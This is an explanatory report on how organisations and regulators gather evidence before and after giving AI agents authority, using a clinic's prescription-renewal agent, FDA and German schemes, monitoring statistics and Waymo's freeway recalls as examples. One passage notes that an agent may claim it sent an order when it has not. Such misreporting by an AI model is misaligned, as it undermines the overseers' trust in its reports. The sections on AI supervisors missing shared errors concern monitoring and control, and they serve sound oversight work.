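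The clinic could use the same formula. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that the harmful error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it is already 90% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, it needs about 750 clean cases instead of 3,000. If it is only 10% confident of that, it needs about 5,200.

For one claim about fatality rates, Zhao and colleagues found that a single death would raise this method's requirement to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 243 million under a standard test. Evidence from one place can also count for less than expected in another. If a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, an assessor who is 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous for the car needs 19 million more miles there. With 80% confidence, the requirement is 170 million, more than if the assessor had ignored the first city. This is because the worst-case calculation includes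 the 20% doubt, which miles in the first city cannot remove. The same formula applies to a new software version.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, instead ask how long the system can continue before the risk of a mishap becomes too high, which is closer to what someone deciding on the next stage needs to know. In the simplest version, the assessor starts with a probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If that probability is 50%, the assessor can be 95% confident of no mishap during further operation lasting 20% as long as the operation already completed. At 82%, the further operation can last as long as the completed operation, and at 92%, it can last five times as long.

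Under those beliefs, the clinic could allow another 200, 1,000 or 5,000 orders after 1,000 clean ones before it had to check again. Each clean period would justify a longer one. The allowance is measured in orders, not months, so ten clinics that adopted the agent together would use it up ten times as fast.

The weak point is the prior belief, because nobody could reasonably be 92% sure that an agent built on a language model has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues accept that such confidence would also be unrealistic for cars on public roads, and suggest relying instead on confidence that the failure rate is very low. Even this weaker belief is hard to justify from careful development alone. They point out that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

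The chance that a safety claim is wrong can add more risk than the failure rate it claims. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the example of a claimed failure rate of one in a billion that has a 99% chance of being right. If the true rate could be one in 1,000 when the claim is wrong, the risk of failure on the next use could be about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate.

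Littlewood and Strigini report that some engineers they respect think putting probabilities on design faults is infeasible and tempts people to delude themselves. The two reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it, and that a calculation may show how little reason there is for confidence. Their argument is the stronger one, as long as whoever supplies the prior has to defend it. For an agent, the best grounds for confidence are likely to be simple safeguards outside the model, such as a dose limit that the prescribing system enforces, because engineers can test those directly. A high benchmark score is much weaker support for a claim of one error in 100,000.

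### Choosing the rate to tolerate

All these methods need someone to supply the rate they test against. Littlewood and Strigini describe the decision to accept a less demanding requirement as a socio-political one about acceptable risk, which technical evidence cannot settle. The clinic could use a fixed limit, the performance of the median professional, or the best care its patients could otherwise get. With invented but plausible rates, the choice changes the size of the test fortyfold:

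| Standard | Harmful error rate | Harmful errors per 100,000 cases | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pharmacist working alone | 4 in 1,000 | 400 | 750 |
| Best available care: a pharmacist checking the agent's drafts | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Fixed limit | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 30,000 |

The median professional is an attractive standard because nobody expects perfection from people. But that professional's errors often go unrecorded, so somebody has to measure them, and the standard changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The average can also be easy to meet. Waymo mainly compares its cars with all drivers in the area, including drunk and distracted ones. When it tests how its software avoids collisions, it uses a stricter model, an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard.

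The right comparison for the clinic is its current care, in which a pharmacist checks the agent's drafts, rather than the median pharmacist. An agent that only matched a pharmacist working alone would quadruple the harm in this example. The same agent could be an improvement where patients would otherwise face a long wait. Kalra and Paddock also mention the option of accepting a system that is at most slightly worse than people if there is good reason to expect it to be better. This can require fewer cases, but someone still has to decide how much worse is tolerable.

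A fixed limit suits harms, such as a fatal overdose, that patients would not accept even at the rate professionals normally cause them. It is also the hardest to verify. At 400 requests a month, the clinic would need more than six years to collect 30,000 error-free cases, and its supplier would almost certainly replace the model before then. For such harms, the clinic should keep requiring the pharmacist's approval or have the prescribing system block the order, however good the agent's record looks.

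## Conditional approval: permission while evidence is still owed

Device regulators often have to decide on a product that looks promising but would take years to study fully. They sometimes grant conditional approval, which lets people use the product while its maker still has to provide specified evidence. Patients get the product sooner, the maker earns money while it finishes the research, and the regulator gets a promise of results by a certain date.

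The value of that promise depends on its terms. The regulator has to decide what evidence the maker owes, who collects it, when the permission ends and what happens if nothing arrives. The end date matters a great deal because approval weakens the maker's incentive to finish the study. Delay costs the maker sales before approval, but afterwards the product is already on sale and the study's results could lead to its removal from the market.

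### The terms of four schemes

FDA can approve a high-risk device on condition that its maker carries out a post-approval study, for example to find out how an implant performs after five years. The maker runs the study under a protocol that FDA has accepted. In 2022 FDA advised makers to enrol the first patient within six months of agreeing the protocol and the last within two years. The approval has no end date. FDA may withdraw it if the maker neglects the study, but it has to start that process itself and offer the maker a hearing. Few AI devices face this condition, since very few go through premarket approval.

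Since 2020, doctors in Germany have been able to prescribe digital health applications, which are apps that help patients monitor or treat an illness. Public health insurance pays for the apps listed by the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices. GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the association of public health insurers, describes the terms in its annual report to parliament. An app in a lower risk class can join the list provisionally, before its maker has shown that it improves care. The maker must then prove a benefit within 12 months, or 24 at the latest, and otherwise the institute should remove the app. Apps in the higher class IIb need proof from the start. All these apps are already certified medical devices, so provisional listing affects whether public insurance pays for them, not whether they can be sold.

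Japan's health ministry set out a two-step approval route for medical software in 2023. The maker first uses early evidence to get approval for a modest claim, such as that an app improves a measurement linked to a disease. It then collects clinical evidence while patients use the product, and applies for a stronger claim, such as that the app improves the disease itself. A maker that never completes the second step keeps at most the modest claim.

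The newest scheme is an FDA pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). It allows selected digital devices to be used before FDA has authorised them.

| Scheme | Early permission | Evidence the maker owes | End of permission | If nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US post-approval studies | Full approval to sell a high-risk device | A study on terms FDA accepts | No end date | FDA may start proceedings to withdraw approval |
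| German provisional listing | Public insurance pays for a lower-risk app | Proof that the app improves care | After 12 months, or 24 at most | The federal institute should remove the app from the list |
| Japanese two-step approval | Approval for a modest claim | Clinical evidence for a stronger claim | Depends on the first approval | The maker doesn't get the stronger claim |
| TEMPO | Use without authorisation, inside one Medicare programme | Real-world data, then an application to FDA | None in FDA's published questions and answers | None in FDA's published questions and answers |

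In all four schemes, the maker collects the evidence that will decide its own product's future.

### TEMPO: use before authorisation

FDA announced TEMPO in December 2025 as a companion to ACCESS, a payment programme in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. ACCESS pays organisations a recurring amount to manage a patient's chronic condition and ties the payment to measurable results, such as lower blood pressure.

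FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the pilot's terms. A maker can ask the agency not to enforce certain rules, which may include those on premarket authorisation, informed consent and ethics review. The exemption covers only care under ACCESS, so a maker that offers the same device for the same purpose outside ACCESS still needs authorisation. FDA expects to choose about ten US companies in each of four areas: early heart and metabolic risk, established heart, kidney and metabolic disease, chronic pain, and depression or anxiety. The device must accompany clinician-supervised treatment and must not present a potential for serious risk.

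FDA suggests that candidates submit safety data, grounds for expecting a benefit, performance goals, a statistical plan and a schedule for interim reports, perhaps every six months. It expects participants to apply for ordinary authorisation eventually and plans to discuss the timing with each one. FDA officials Jacobs and Bernstein add in their presentation, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, that taking part does not indicate how FDA will decide that application, and that the maker may need more data than the pilot produces.

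These terms are much clearer about which devices can enter than about how they leave. FDA's answers give no deadline for a device to leave and no penalty for a maker whose evidence is late. But FDA has only declined to enforce the law, and it could presumably resume enforcement more easily than it could withdraw a formal approval. Medicare provides a second check. Jacobs and Bernstein note that it may expel organisations that miss standards for quality, safety or outcomes, and will publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were. But expelling one organisation would not stop others from using the same device.

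According to *Access Unlocked Part 2*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, organisations must tell patients that the device is in an FDA pilot and that certain data will go to the agency.

On July 22, FDA (2026) announced the first participant, Dexcom, a maker of glucose sensors. Its Glucose Health Program combines sensor data with "AI insights" and tailored guidance to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (FDA, 2026) notes that the agency has not yet evaluated how effective the pilot's devices are for these uses.

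Three more companies had joined by August 21, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. SonderMind is making an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety, Cadence Solutions has a tool that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medicines, and Limbic has an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy. MedTech Dive reported in September that Limbic's agent works through phone calls. The Cadence and Limbic products use generative AI. TEMPO has created a route into care for a kind of product that, by FDA's count, has not yet passed an ordinary review.

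Limbic's product also tests the rule about serious risk. People with significant depression may mention suicidal thoughts on a call, and a clinician can supervise the treatment without listening to every call. FDA must have concluded that the product's safeguards are good enough, but it published the list of participants without explaining its reasoning.

The pilot's results will be hard to interpret without a comparison group. Patients tend to join a blood pressure programme after a high reading, and the next reading is often lower even if nothing is done. Depression also improves in many people without treatment. If 60% of Limbic's patients improve, FDA will need to know how many similar patients improved without the calls. FDA has asked for a statistical plan, which could include such a comparison, but does not list a control group among the things a candidate should propose.

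### What happened when the evidence fell due

Germany has the most complete record, because every provisional listing eventually has to end in a decision. GKV-Spitzenverband counts 74 apps that joined the list by the end of 2025. Only 14 had proof of benefit when they joined. The other 60 entered provisionally, with these results:

| Outcome by December 31, 2025 | Apps | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
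| Permanent listing | 34 | 57% |
| Still provisional | 10 | 17% |
| Removed | 16 | 27% |

*DiGA-Report 2025* (Meskendahl and Bachmann, 2026), a report for the app makers' association, leaves out the ten unfinished trials and puts the success rate at nearly 70%. The final rate for this group will be between 57% and 73%, depending on how those ten turn out. According to the insurers, one in five of the 34 successful apps kept only part of its original scope, so makers proved everything they had set out to prove in about 27 of the 50 finished trials, or just over half.

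The makers see the high success rate as proof that the trial year is valuable. The insurers want to abolish provisional listing because they paid for 16 apps that, they say, could not show a benefit. Each side has money at stake. The removals are the strongest evidence for the scheme because they show that a deadline can end a product's privileges. They also show the harm that provisional listing can do, although for low-risk apps much of that harm is lost money and patients' time.

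GKV-Spitzenverband reports that some apps stayed provisional beyond the 24-month limit, for example while their makers fought the institute in court, and that a few returned to the list after removal. Insurers had to keep paying throughout. A maker sets its own price for the first year, on average €544, while negotiated prices average €227. The negotiated price applies retroactively from the 13th month, but insurers have to pay the difference up front, a total of €63 million since 2020. They can't always recover it, because some makers have become insolvent. The scheme therefore pays makers the most before they have proved a benefit. In 2025 several makers cut their prices during the trial, apparently to avoid a large repayment later.

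Questions about the evidence can remain even after an app is permanently listed. In a foreword to Meskendahl and Bachmann's report, the head of the federal institute writes that makers of permanently listed apps have consistently submitted randomised trials, but cites a 2025 review that found large differences in the studies' design and length and possible bias in their results. According to Covington's *Germany Changes Rules for Digital Health Applications* (2026), makers will also have to send the institute data on use, satisfaction and health every six months from April 2027. Patients can decline the surveys, so people who liked an app may be overrepresented.

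US post-approval studies have no comparable decision point. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 313 studies that FDA had ordered from 2007 to early 2015. Most were still running, and about a fifth of those were behind schedule. This is a fairly good record for clinical research, and it predates FDA's advice on enrolment. But even a study that is on schedule can be years from a result, and surgeons continue to implant the device in the meantime.

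Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness because of an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is likely to predict a real benefit. The main evidence comes later, when the company must confirm that benefit in a further trial. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished trials, and that 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date.

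Even a trial that finds no benefit may not end the permission quickly. FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial had found no benefit by 2019, and FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the maker contested it and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. A few months earlier, Congress had changed the law so that FDA can require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. Companies must now also report progress about every six months, and FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawal, though the approval still continues until FDA acts.

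Japan went further for treatments made from living cells or genes. Since 2014 it has been able to approve them for up to seven years, and they can stay on the market after that only if the company has confirmed their benefit. Two of these products left the market in 2024 after their companies failed to confirm a benefit. One, a sheet of muscle cells for heart failure, had won approval in 2015 and later received an extension. An expiry date puts the burden of confirming the benefit on the company, but an unconfirmed treatment can stay on the market longer if officials are willing to extend the date.

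### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper raises the possibility of a similar bargain for generative AI devices in general. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" and rely more on monitoring after release. In return, according to Arnold & Porter, there would be robust monitoring, re-evaluation and control of changes. RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach* reports that commenters gave FDA widely differing advice.

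Innolitics, the consultancy that sells testing services to device makers, considers this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a premarket study tests only one model version in one group of patients, months before launch. The maker pays for the study before earning anything, and the cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring after launch covers the version patients use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. This argument is serious for a product whose supplier may replace the model twice a year, because a two-year study could produce precise results about a version that is no longer in use.

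Innolitics also says that the exchange would give FDA more evidence, but this is doubtful, because it says in the same passage that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. If so, FDA could get the monitoring data without the exchange by requiring makers to submit them, and would not have to give up part of the premarket study. The exchange produces more evidence only if FDA demands monitoring that makers would not otherwise do.

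The main risk of conditional approval is to patients. Suppose a device makes a harmful error with one patient in 200. A premarket study of 600 patients would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem and would expose about three people to it, probably with a doctor watching. If the maker skips the study and 20,000 patients use the device before the first review of the monitoring data, about 100 of them will experience a harmful error. A slower release would reduce that number, but the delay would also harm people if the device helps those who would otherwise get no care.

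Withdrawing approval is also harder than refusing it. By the time bad results arrive, clinics have reorganised their work around the product, some patients like it, and the maker has income to fund a legal challenge. A regulator that plans to rely on later evidence needs to be confident that it will act on that evidence, and Makena's history is not encouraging.

It is also uncertain who would do the monitoring. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring. She said current standards are too loose and vendors don't always make sure their products keep working well. MedTech Dive also reported that the device makers' association AdvaMed, in an earlier consultation, opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements"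 for monitoring AI devices. If FDA relaxes its premarket demands and the industry then succeeds in keeping the monitoring flexible, patients will lose premarket protection without getting stricter monitoring in return.

The idea of conditional approval is older than generative AI. Lenz points out that FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows it to authorise a device when questions about effectiveness remain, if postmarket data can answer them. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to do so. That reluctance may be sensible for harms that take a long time to appear. A tool that suggests a cream for poison ivy is a good candidate for lighter premarket testing, because the patient soon notices if the rash gets worse. A tool that renews blood thinners is a poor candidate, because a missed drug interaction may cause bleeding weeks later, and the hospital that treats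 the patient may never connect it to the renewal.

### Permission that lapses

An organisation that gives an agent more autonomy has to choose whether the permission lasts until someone objects or lapses unless someone renews it. Under the first rule, the agent keeps running if a report is late or a manager is too busy to act. Under the second, the same neglect brings back human review. FDA's device approvals follow the first rule, as does a coding agent's setting to "always allow" a type of command, which a user may choose and have forgotten months later. Utah's prescribing pilot is closer to the second, since it ends after 12 months unless the state extends it.

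Whether permission should lapse or continue when evidence is late depends on whether it would be worse to suspend a good agent or keep a bad one. At the clinic, about 60 of each month's 400 requests are routine blood pressure renewals of the kind it wants to hand over. If permission lapsed and the pharmacist needed two minutes to check each one, the checks would take about two hours a month, which is much better than leaving a bad agent unchecked. But an agent that shuts off gas leaks at night shouldn't lose its permission at midnight because a signature is missing.

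The clinic also has to promise evidence it can collect. At sixty renewals a month, it handles 180 in a quarter. If all 180 are clean, the rule of three rules out only harmful error rates above about 1.7%. Ruling out rates above 0.3% takes 1,000 clean cases, or nearly 17 months. The clinic could pool its results with other clinics that use the same configuration in similar settings. Otherwise, it could grant permission for three months at a time, cap the number of unreviewed orders, and base each extension on all the evidence so far.

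At this smaller scale, the clinic can avoid several of the regulators' difficulties. The outside pharmacist who will judge the agent should start work before the permission takes effect, for the same reason that Congress let FDA require confirmatory trials to be under way. The clinic should allow one extension at most and write down who may grant it. It should also be able to renew only part of the permission, as in Germany, where some apps kept only part of their scope. The agent might keep its authority over one common tablet and lose it over another that accounted for most of the corrections. Renewal has to require a signed review of the evidence, because if a manager can renew with one click on a reminder email, the permission will in practice last until someone objects.

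The clinic has one advantage over drug and device regulators, because it can give the agent a login for its prescribing system that expires on a set date. Germany's institute, by contrast, has to remove an app and may then have to defend the decision in court. When the login expires, the agent's supplier has to ask for more time, and the orders go back to the pharmacist while the supplier waits. The login should still let the agent finish or hand over a task it has already begun, so that a patient whose renewal is half complete at the deadline doesn't go without tablets.

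## Watching agents after release and taking authority back

An expiry date limits how long a bad agent can keep its authority, but a fault can appear the day after a renewal. The clinic also needs a way to notice problems between reviews, and someone who can act on them. Regulators call this monitoring postmarket surveillance, which means collecting and reviewing evidence about a product in ordinary use. For medical devices, most of it starts when someone reports a problem.

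### From one error to a recall

Suppose an American patient's insulin app misrecognizes a spoken glucose reading and calculates too high a dose, and the patient is hospitalized with dangerously low blood sugar. The error can be reported only if someone suspects the app, and they may not, because low blood sugar is common among people who take insulin. If the hospital suspects the app, it must report the injury to the maker within ten working days. Patients and doctors' private practices may report it but don't have to.

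*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes what the maker must then report to FDA: deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The maker usually has 30 days to report, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. FDA puts the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

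FDA can follow up by inspecting the maker's complaint files. For some moderate- and high-risk devices, it can also order a new study years after the product goes on sale. If the app needs correcting, the maker normally starts a recall itself, and FDA rarely has to order one. A software recall often means an update or a warning, so the product may stay in the clinic.

European and British law requires makers to do more before anything goes wrong. Britain's current rules took effect in June 2025 and largely follow the European ones.

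| Duty | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a serious incident | Usually within 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Within 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline; 2 for a serious public health threat | Same limits as the EU |
| Report a rising trend in lesser problems | No general duty | Yes, if the rise is statistically significant | Yes |
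| Write periodic safety reports | Yearly, for devices with premarket approval | Yearly for the higher risk classes, every two years for class IIa | Similar to the EU |
| Have a surveillance plan for each device | If FDA orders one or requires it at approval | Yes | Yes |

The duty to report trends suits AI better than the other reporting duties, because software that becomes slightly less accurate may never produce a single case serious enough to report. But a maker can only report a trend it has been measuring. In the United States, where nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, most makers don't have to file trend reports or yearly reports.

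### What the reports and recalls reveal

Babic and colleagues tested how well the American system works for AI. They matched AI devices cleared through 510(k) with MAUDE reports from 2010 through 2023, which gave them 823 devices and 943 reports. Of the reports, 857 described malfunctions, 84 described injuries and two described deaths. Both people who died used a glucose monitor, and nothing in either report suggested that it was to blame.

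The glucose monitor and a product that identifies microbes in a laboratory accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these were the worst devices, since their makers may have been the most diligent about reporting. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both were of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

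The reports also leave out a lot. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% for devices in general. Some gave the wrong cause. One maker reported an injury after its heart analysis missed a patient's disease, then traced the mistake to a human analyst rather than the software. Reports could easily attribute an agent's mistake to a person. For example, one might record "pharmacist error" when the pharmacist had approved the agent's bad draft.

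A form designed for single events cannot capture some AI faults. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that one case doesn't show whether the software malfunctioned. The software is clearly wrong if only 30 of 100 patients given that estimate have the disease, but no individual report would show this. Doctors who find a tool useless and stop looking at it also don't usually file a report.

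Even complete reports could not give an error rate. The number of reports equals the number of uses, times the error rate, times the share of errors that people report, and MAUDE contains only the number of reports. Suppose one device has 50 reports from a million uses, and people report half of its errors. It has made 100 errors, or one in 10,000 uses. A second device has five reports from 10,000 uses, and people report a tenth of its errors. It has made 50 errors, or one in 200 uses, so its error rate is 50 times the first device's even though it has a tenth as many reports.

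Recalls are a stronger signal, because someone has decided that the product needs fixing. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices on FDA's list with its recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, with 109 events. Makers started 79 of the recalls (43%) within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. At the end of the study, 108 were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

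Lee and colleagues then compared the recalls with the testing described in the FDA's public summaries. After they adjusted for medical specialty, period of clearance and type of company, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This is consistent with skipped testing leading to early recalls, but doesn't prove it. A maker may have tested a device without the summary mentioning it, and makers may skip testing for the kinds of product that fail more often anyway. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early, though large companies may also be better at finding and reporting faults.

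Other studies give similar figures. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 43 of 903 devices were recalled, half of them within about 1.2 years. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also links missing information on clinical performance to a higher risk of recall. These studies draw largely on the same FDA list, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if their data were independent. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* finds that 5.8% of devices were recalled and 5.2% had any adverse event report, both below the rates for other 510(k) devices. The lower rates may mean that AI devices are safer or that their errors are harder to recognise.

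### Looking for trouble without waiting for a report

Active monitoring means measuring the product's behaviour on a schedule, whether or not anyone has complained. In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA considers several ways to do this for generative devices, and the agency had already asked for ideas in 2025, including on what should trigger a reassessment, according to Malek, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring. FDA's outside advisers have suggested regular reviews of chat transcripts and a central database of errors sorted by severity, RAPS reported.

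The clinic could start by tracking its agent's inputs, such as the share of patients over 80, the number of medicines each patient takes, and how often a blood test is missing. These figures are easy to collect and available the same day. If they shift, the agent is seeing different cases from the ones the clinic tested it on, though it may still be handling them well.

Outputs are just as easy to count. If the agent has been escalating 28% of requests and the figure falls to 15% in a week, something has changed. But the count doesn't show whether the agent is now missing dangerous cases or has stopped escalating safe ones to the pharmacist.

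To find out whether the agent is renewing prescriptions correctly, a pharmacist has to read a random sample of its orders. Patients' later health matters even more, but evidence about it comes late and is hard to interpret. A patient on a blood thinner may bleed six weeks after a bad renewal, and some patients bleed after good ones.

The clinic can also regularly rerun a fixed set of test cases. Innolitics proposed doing this nightly to FDA in 2024, to catch a cloud supplier that changes its model without notice. With 500 cases, a fall in accuracy from 98% to 95% would raise the expected number of errors from 10 to 25, which someone would probably notice the next morning. The test has to use the same instructions and tools as real requests, or it will miss changes to them. It can't detect a change in the patients, because the test cases stay the same.

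That limitation helps the clinic find the cause of a problem. If results in the pharmacist's sample get worse while those in the nightly test stay steady, the clinic should look first at its patients and records. If both get worse on the same day, the supplier has probably changed something.

### Adding up small increases

Someone still has to decide when a bad week is more than bad luck. The online retailer's specification has a supervisor check 50 small refunds each week. Suppose that about one of the 50 is usually wrong, and the retailer wants to know quickly if this rises to three. A cumulative sum chart, which quality engineers have used since the 1950s, keeps a running score:

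S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is the number of wrong refunds found this week and k is an allowance, set between the normal count and the worrying one. A week with more than k errors raises the score and a week with fewer lowers it, but never below zero, so a long good spell can't hide a later decline. The retailer acts when S reaches a threshold h. With k = 2 and h = 4, nine invented weeks might look like this:

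| Week | Wrong refunds (x) | x − k | Score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 4: alarm |

The last four weeks contain 12 errors in 200 refunds, three times the usual rate. The supervisor might have dismissed the errors in any one of those weeks alone.

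If errors occur independently, these settings give a false alarm about once in ten years on average, and take a little over four weeks to detect a rise from one error a week to three. A simpler rule, such as acting on five errors in any one week, would give a false alarm about every five years and take more than five weeks to detect the same rise. The retailer could lower h to get earlier warnings, but it would also get more false alarms. It also has to keep checking 50 refunds a week, because a supervisor who checks only 25 will find fewer errors, and the score will fall even if the agent hasn't improved.

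A four-week delay is acceptable for $40 refunds but far too long for fatal overdoses. The clinic should stop the agent after a single error of that kind and use the chart for minor mistakes, which are common enough to count.

### When a correct warning looks wrong

Monitoring becomes harder when people act on the software's warnings. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as about to deteriorate, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 45 of the 60 cases. Only 15 patients deteriorate, so 15% of the warnings appear correct in the records, although 60% were. If staff had prevented all 60 cases, none of the warnings would appear correct.

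Someone who trusted those records might make the model less sensitive. Retraining the model on them could be worse, since it would learn that patients with these symptoms usually do well and might stop issuing warnings for such patients.

The same problem arises when the clinic's agent escalates a patient whose kidneys are failing. The pharmacist lowers the dose, nothing bad happens, and the escalation looks unnecessary. Utah avoided this problem in its prescribing pilot by having physicians judge whether each escalation was appropriate, instead of waiting to see whether the patient came to harm. The clinic can do the same if its log records what information the agent had when it escalated and what the pharmacist did next.

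Withholding some warnings at random would give a clearer answer, because the hospital could see what happens when nobody acts. This would be hard to defend for warnings that probably save lives, but reasonable for warnings that staff already doubt or that concern mild harms.

### What an agent's log leaves out

An agent can record every search, message and order. These records give the clinic the total number of actions, the denominator that MAUDE lacks, and often the cause of an error. If the agent renewed the wrong drug, the log may show that it opened the wrong patient's record four steps earlier.

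But the log covers only the agent's side of events. If a patient misreads the agent's message and takes the new tablets on top of the old ones, the log would show a successful order. If another gives up after the third question and runs out of medicine, it would show an abandoned chat. An agent may also report that it has sent an order when it hasn't, so the clinic should count orders using the prescribing system, not the agent's summary.

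The clinic could find some of these harms by phoning 20 randomly chosen patients a month, including some who never finished their request. It should also tell patients that an agent handled their request. Otherwise, neither a patient with a problem nor the doctor who hears about it will have a reason to bring up the agent.

Some faults are too rare for a single clinic to notice. A fault that affects one order in 2,000 would appear about once every five months at a clinic with 400 requests a month, and would look like a one-off each time. Across 100 such clinics, it would appear 20 times a month. Patients report problems to the clinics, so the supplier can see the pattern only if the clinics pass on their cases. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among makers, clinicians, health institutions and others. A good start would be a contract that requires the clinic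 to report errors and the supplier to tell every clinic about them.

### Using one agent to watch another

Pharmacists can't read everything, so one option is to have a second AI system do it. Innolitics reports that FDA asks in its August paper whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. A supervisory agent could check every order before it goes out, instead of checking a sample afterwards.

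The main objection to having one agent supervise another, as with AI graders, is that both may have the same faults. Suppose the first agent makes 200 bad orders in 10,000, and the supervisor missed 10% of bad orders in testing. If it misses them at random, 20 bad orders will reach patients. But if half of the 200 come from an outdated list of drug interactions that both agents use, the supervisor will miss all 100 of those and about ten of the others, so about 110 will reach patients. A test that included only other kinds of error would not reveal this problem.

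Buying the second model from another company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. The questions were not medical orders, and spotting a mistake differs from avoiding one, but the result is a good reason not to assume that two models' errors are independent.

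The independence FDA wants from graders addresses conflicts of interest more than shared mistakes. Innolitics has proposed that engineers and radiologists audit an AI grader and require acceptance rates above 95%, with a second model checking the first. An overall agreement rate is a poor test when errors are rare. If 2% of orders are bad, a supervisor that approves everything will agree with a perfect expert 98% of the time.

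The clinic would do better to test the supervisor on real mistakes that people have found in the agent's work and count how many it catches, much as Anthropic did for Claude Code's auto mode. The clinic could safely let the supervisor block orders, since a wrong block takes a few minutes of the pharmacist's time. It shouldn't count the supervisor's approval as evidence that the agent needs less human review.

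### Taking back part of an agent's authority

When monitoring finds a problem, the clinic has several options short of abandoning the agent:

- Rollback returns the agent to an earlier version. It works if an update caused the problem and the old version still runs, which depends on whether the supplier has kept the old model available.
- Narrower scope removes a drug, a group of patients or a type of action. The clinic has to know where the errors are, and the system has to recognise those cases reliably.
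- Restored review lets the agent keep drafting orders, but a pharmacist approves each one again. It needs no diagnosis of the fault, only enough pharmacists.
- Suspension stops the agent completely. This makes sense if its drafts are misleading the reviewers or if someone may have taken control of it.

If nobody knows the cause yet, the clinic should withdraw more authority than seems necessary and restore some of it as the cause becomes clearer. Waymo's trouble with freeways in 2026 shows how hard it can be to restore authority.

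In April, six Waymo driverless cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to the company's report to the federal vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working, and the company restricted freeway driving again the next day. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began sending out new software on June 16 and returned to freeways on June 25.

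*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem came back, with Waymo's cars having eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. On November 6, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

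On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A spokesperson told the broadcaster KQED that the incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

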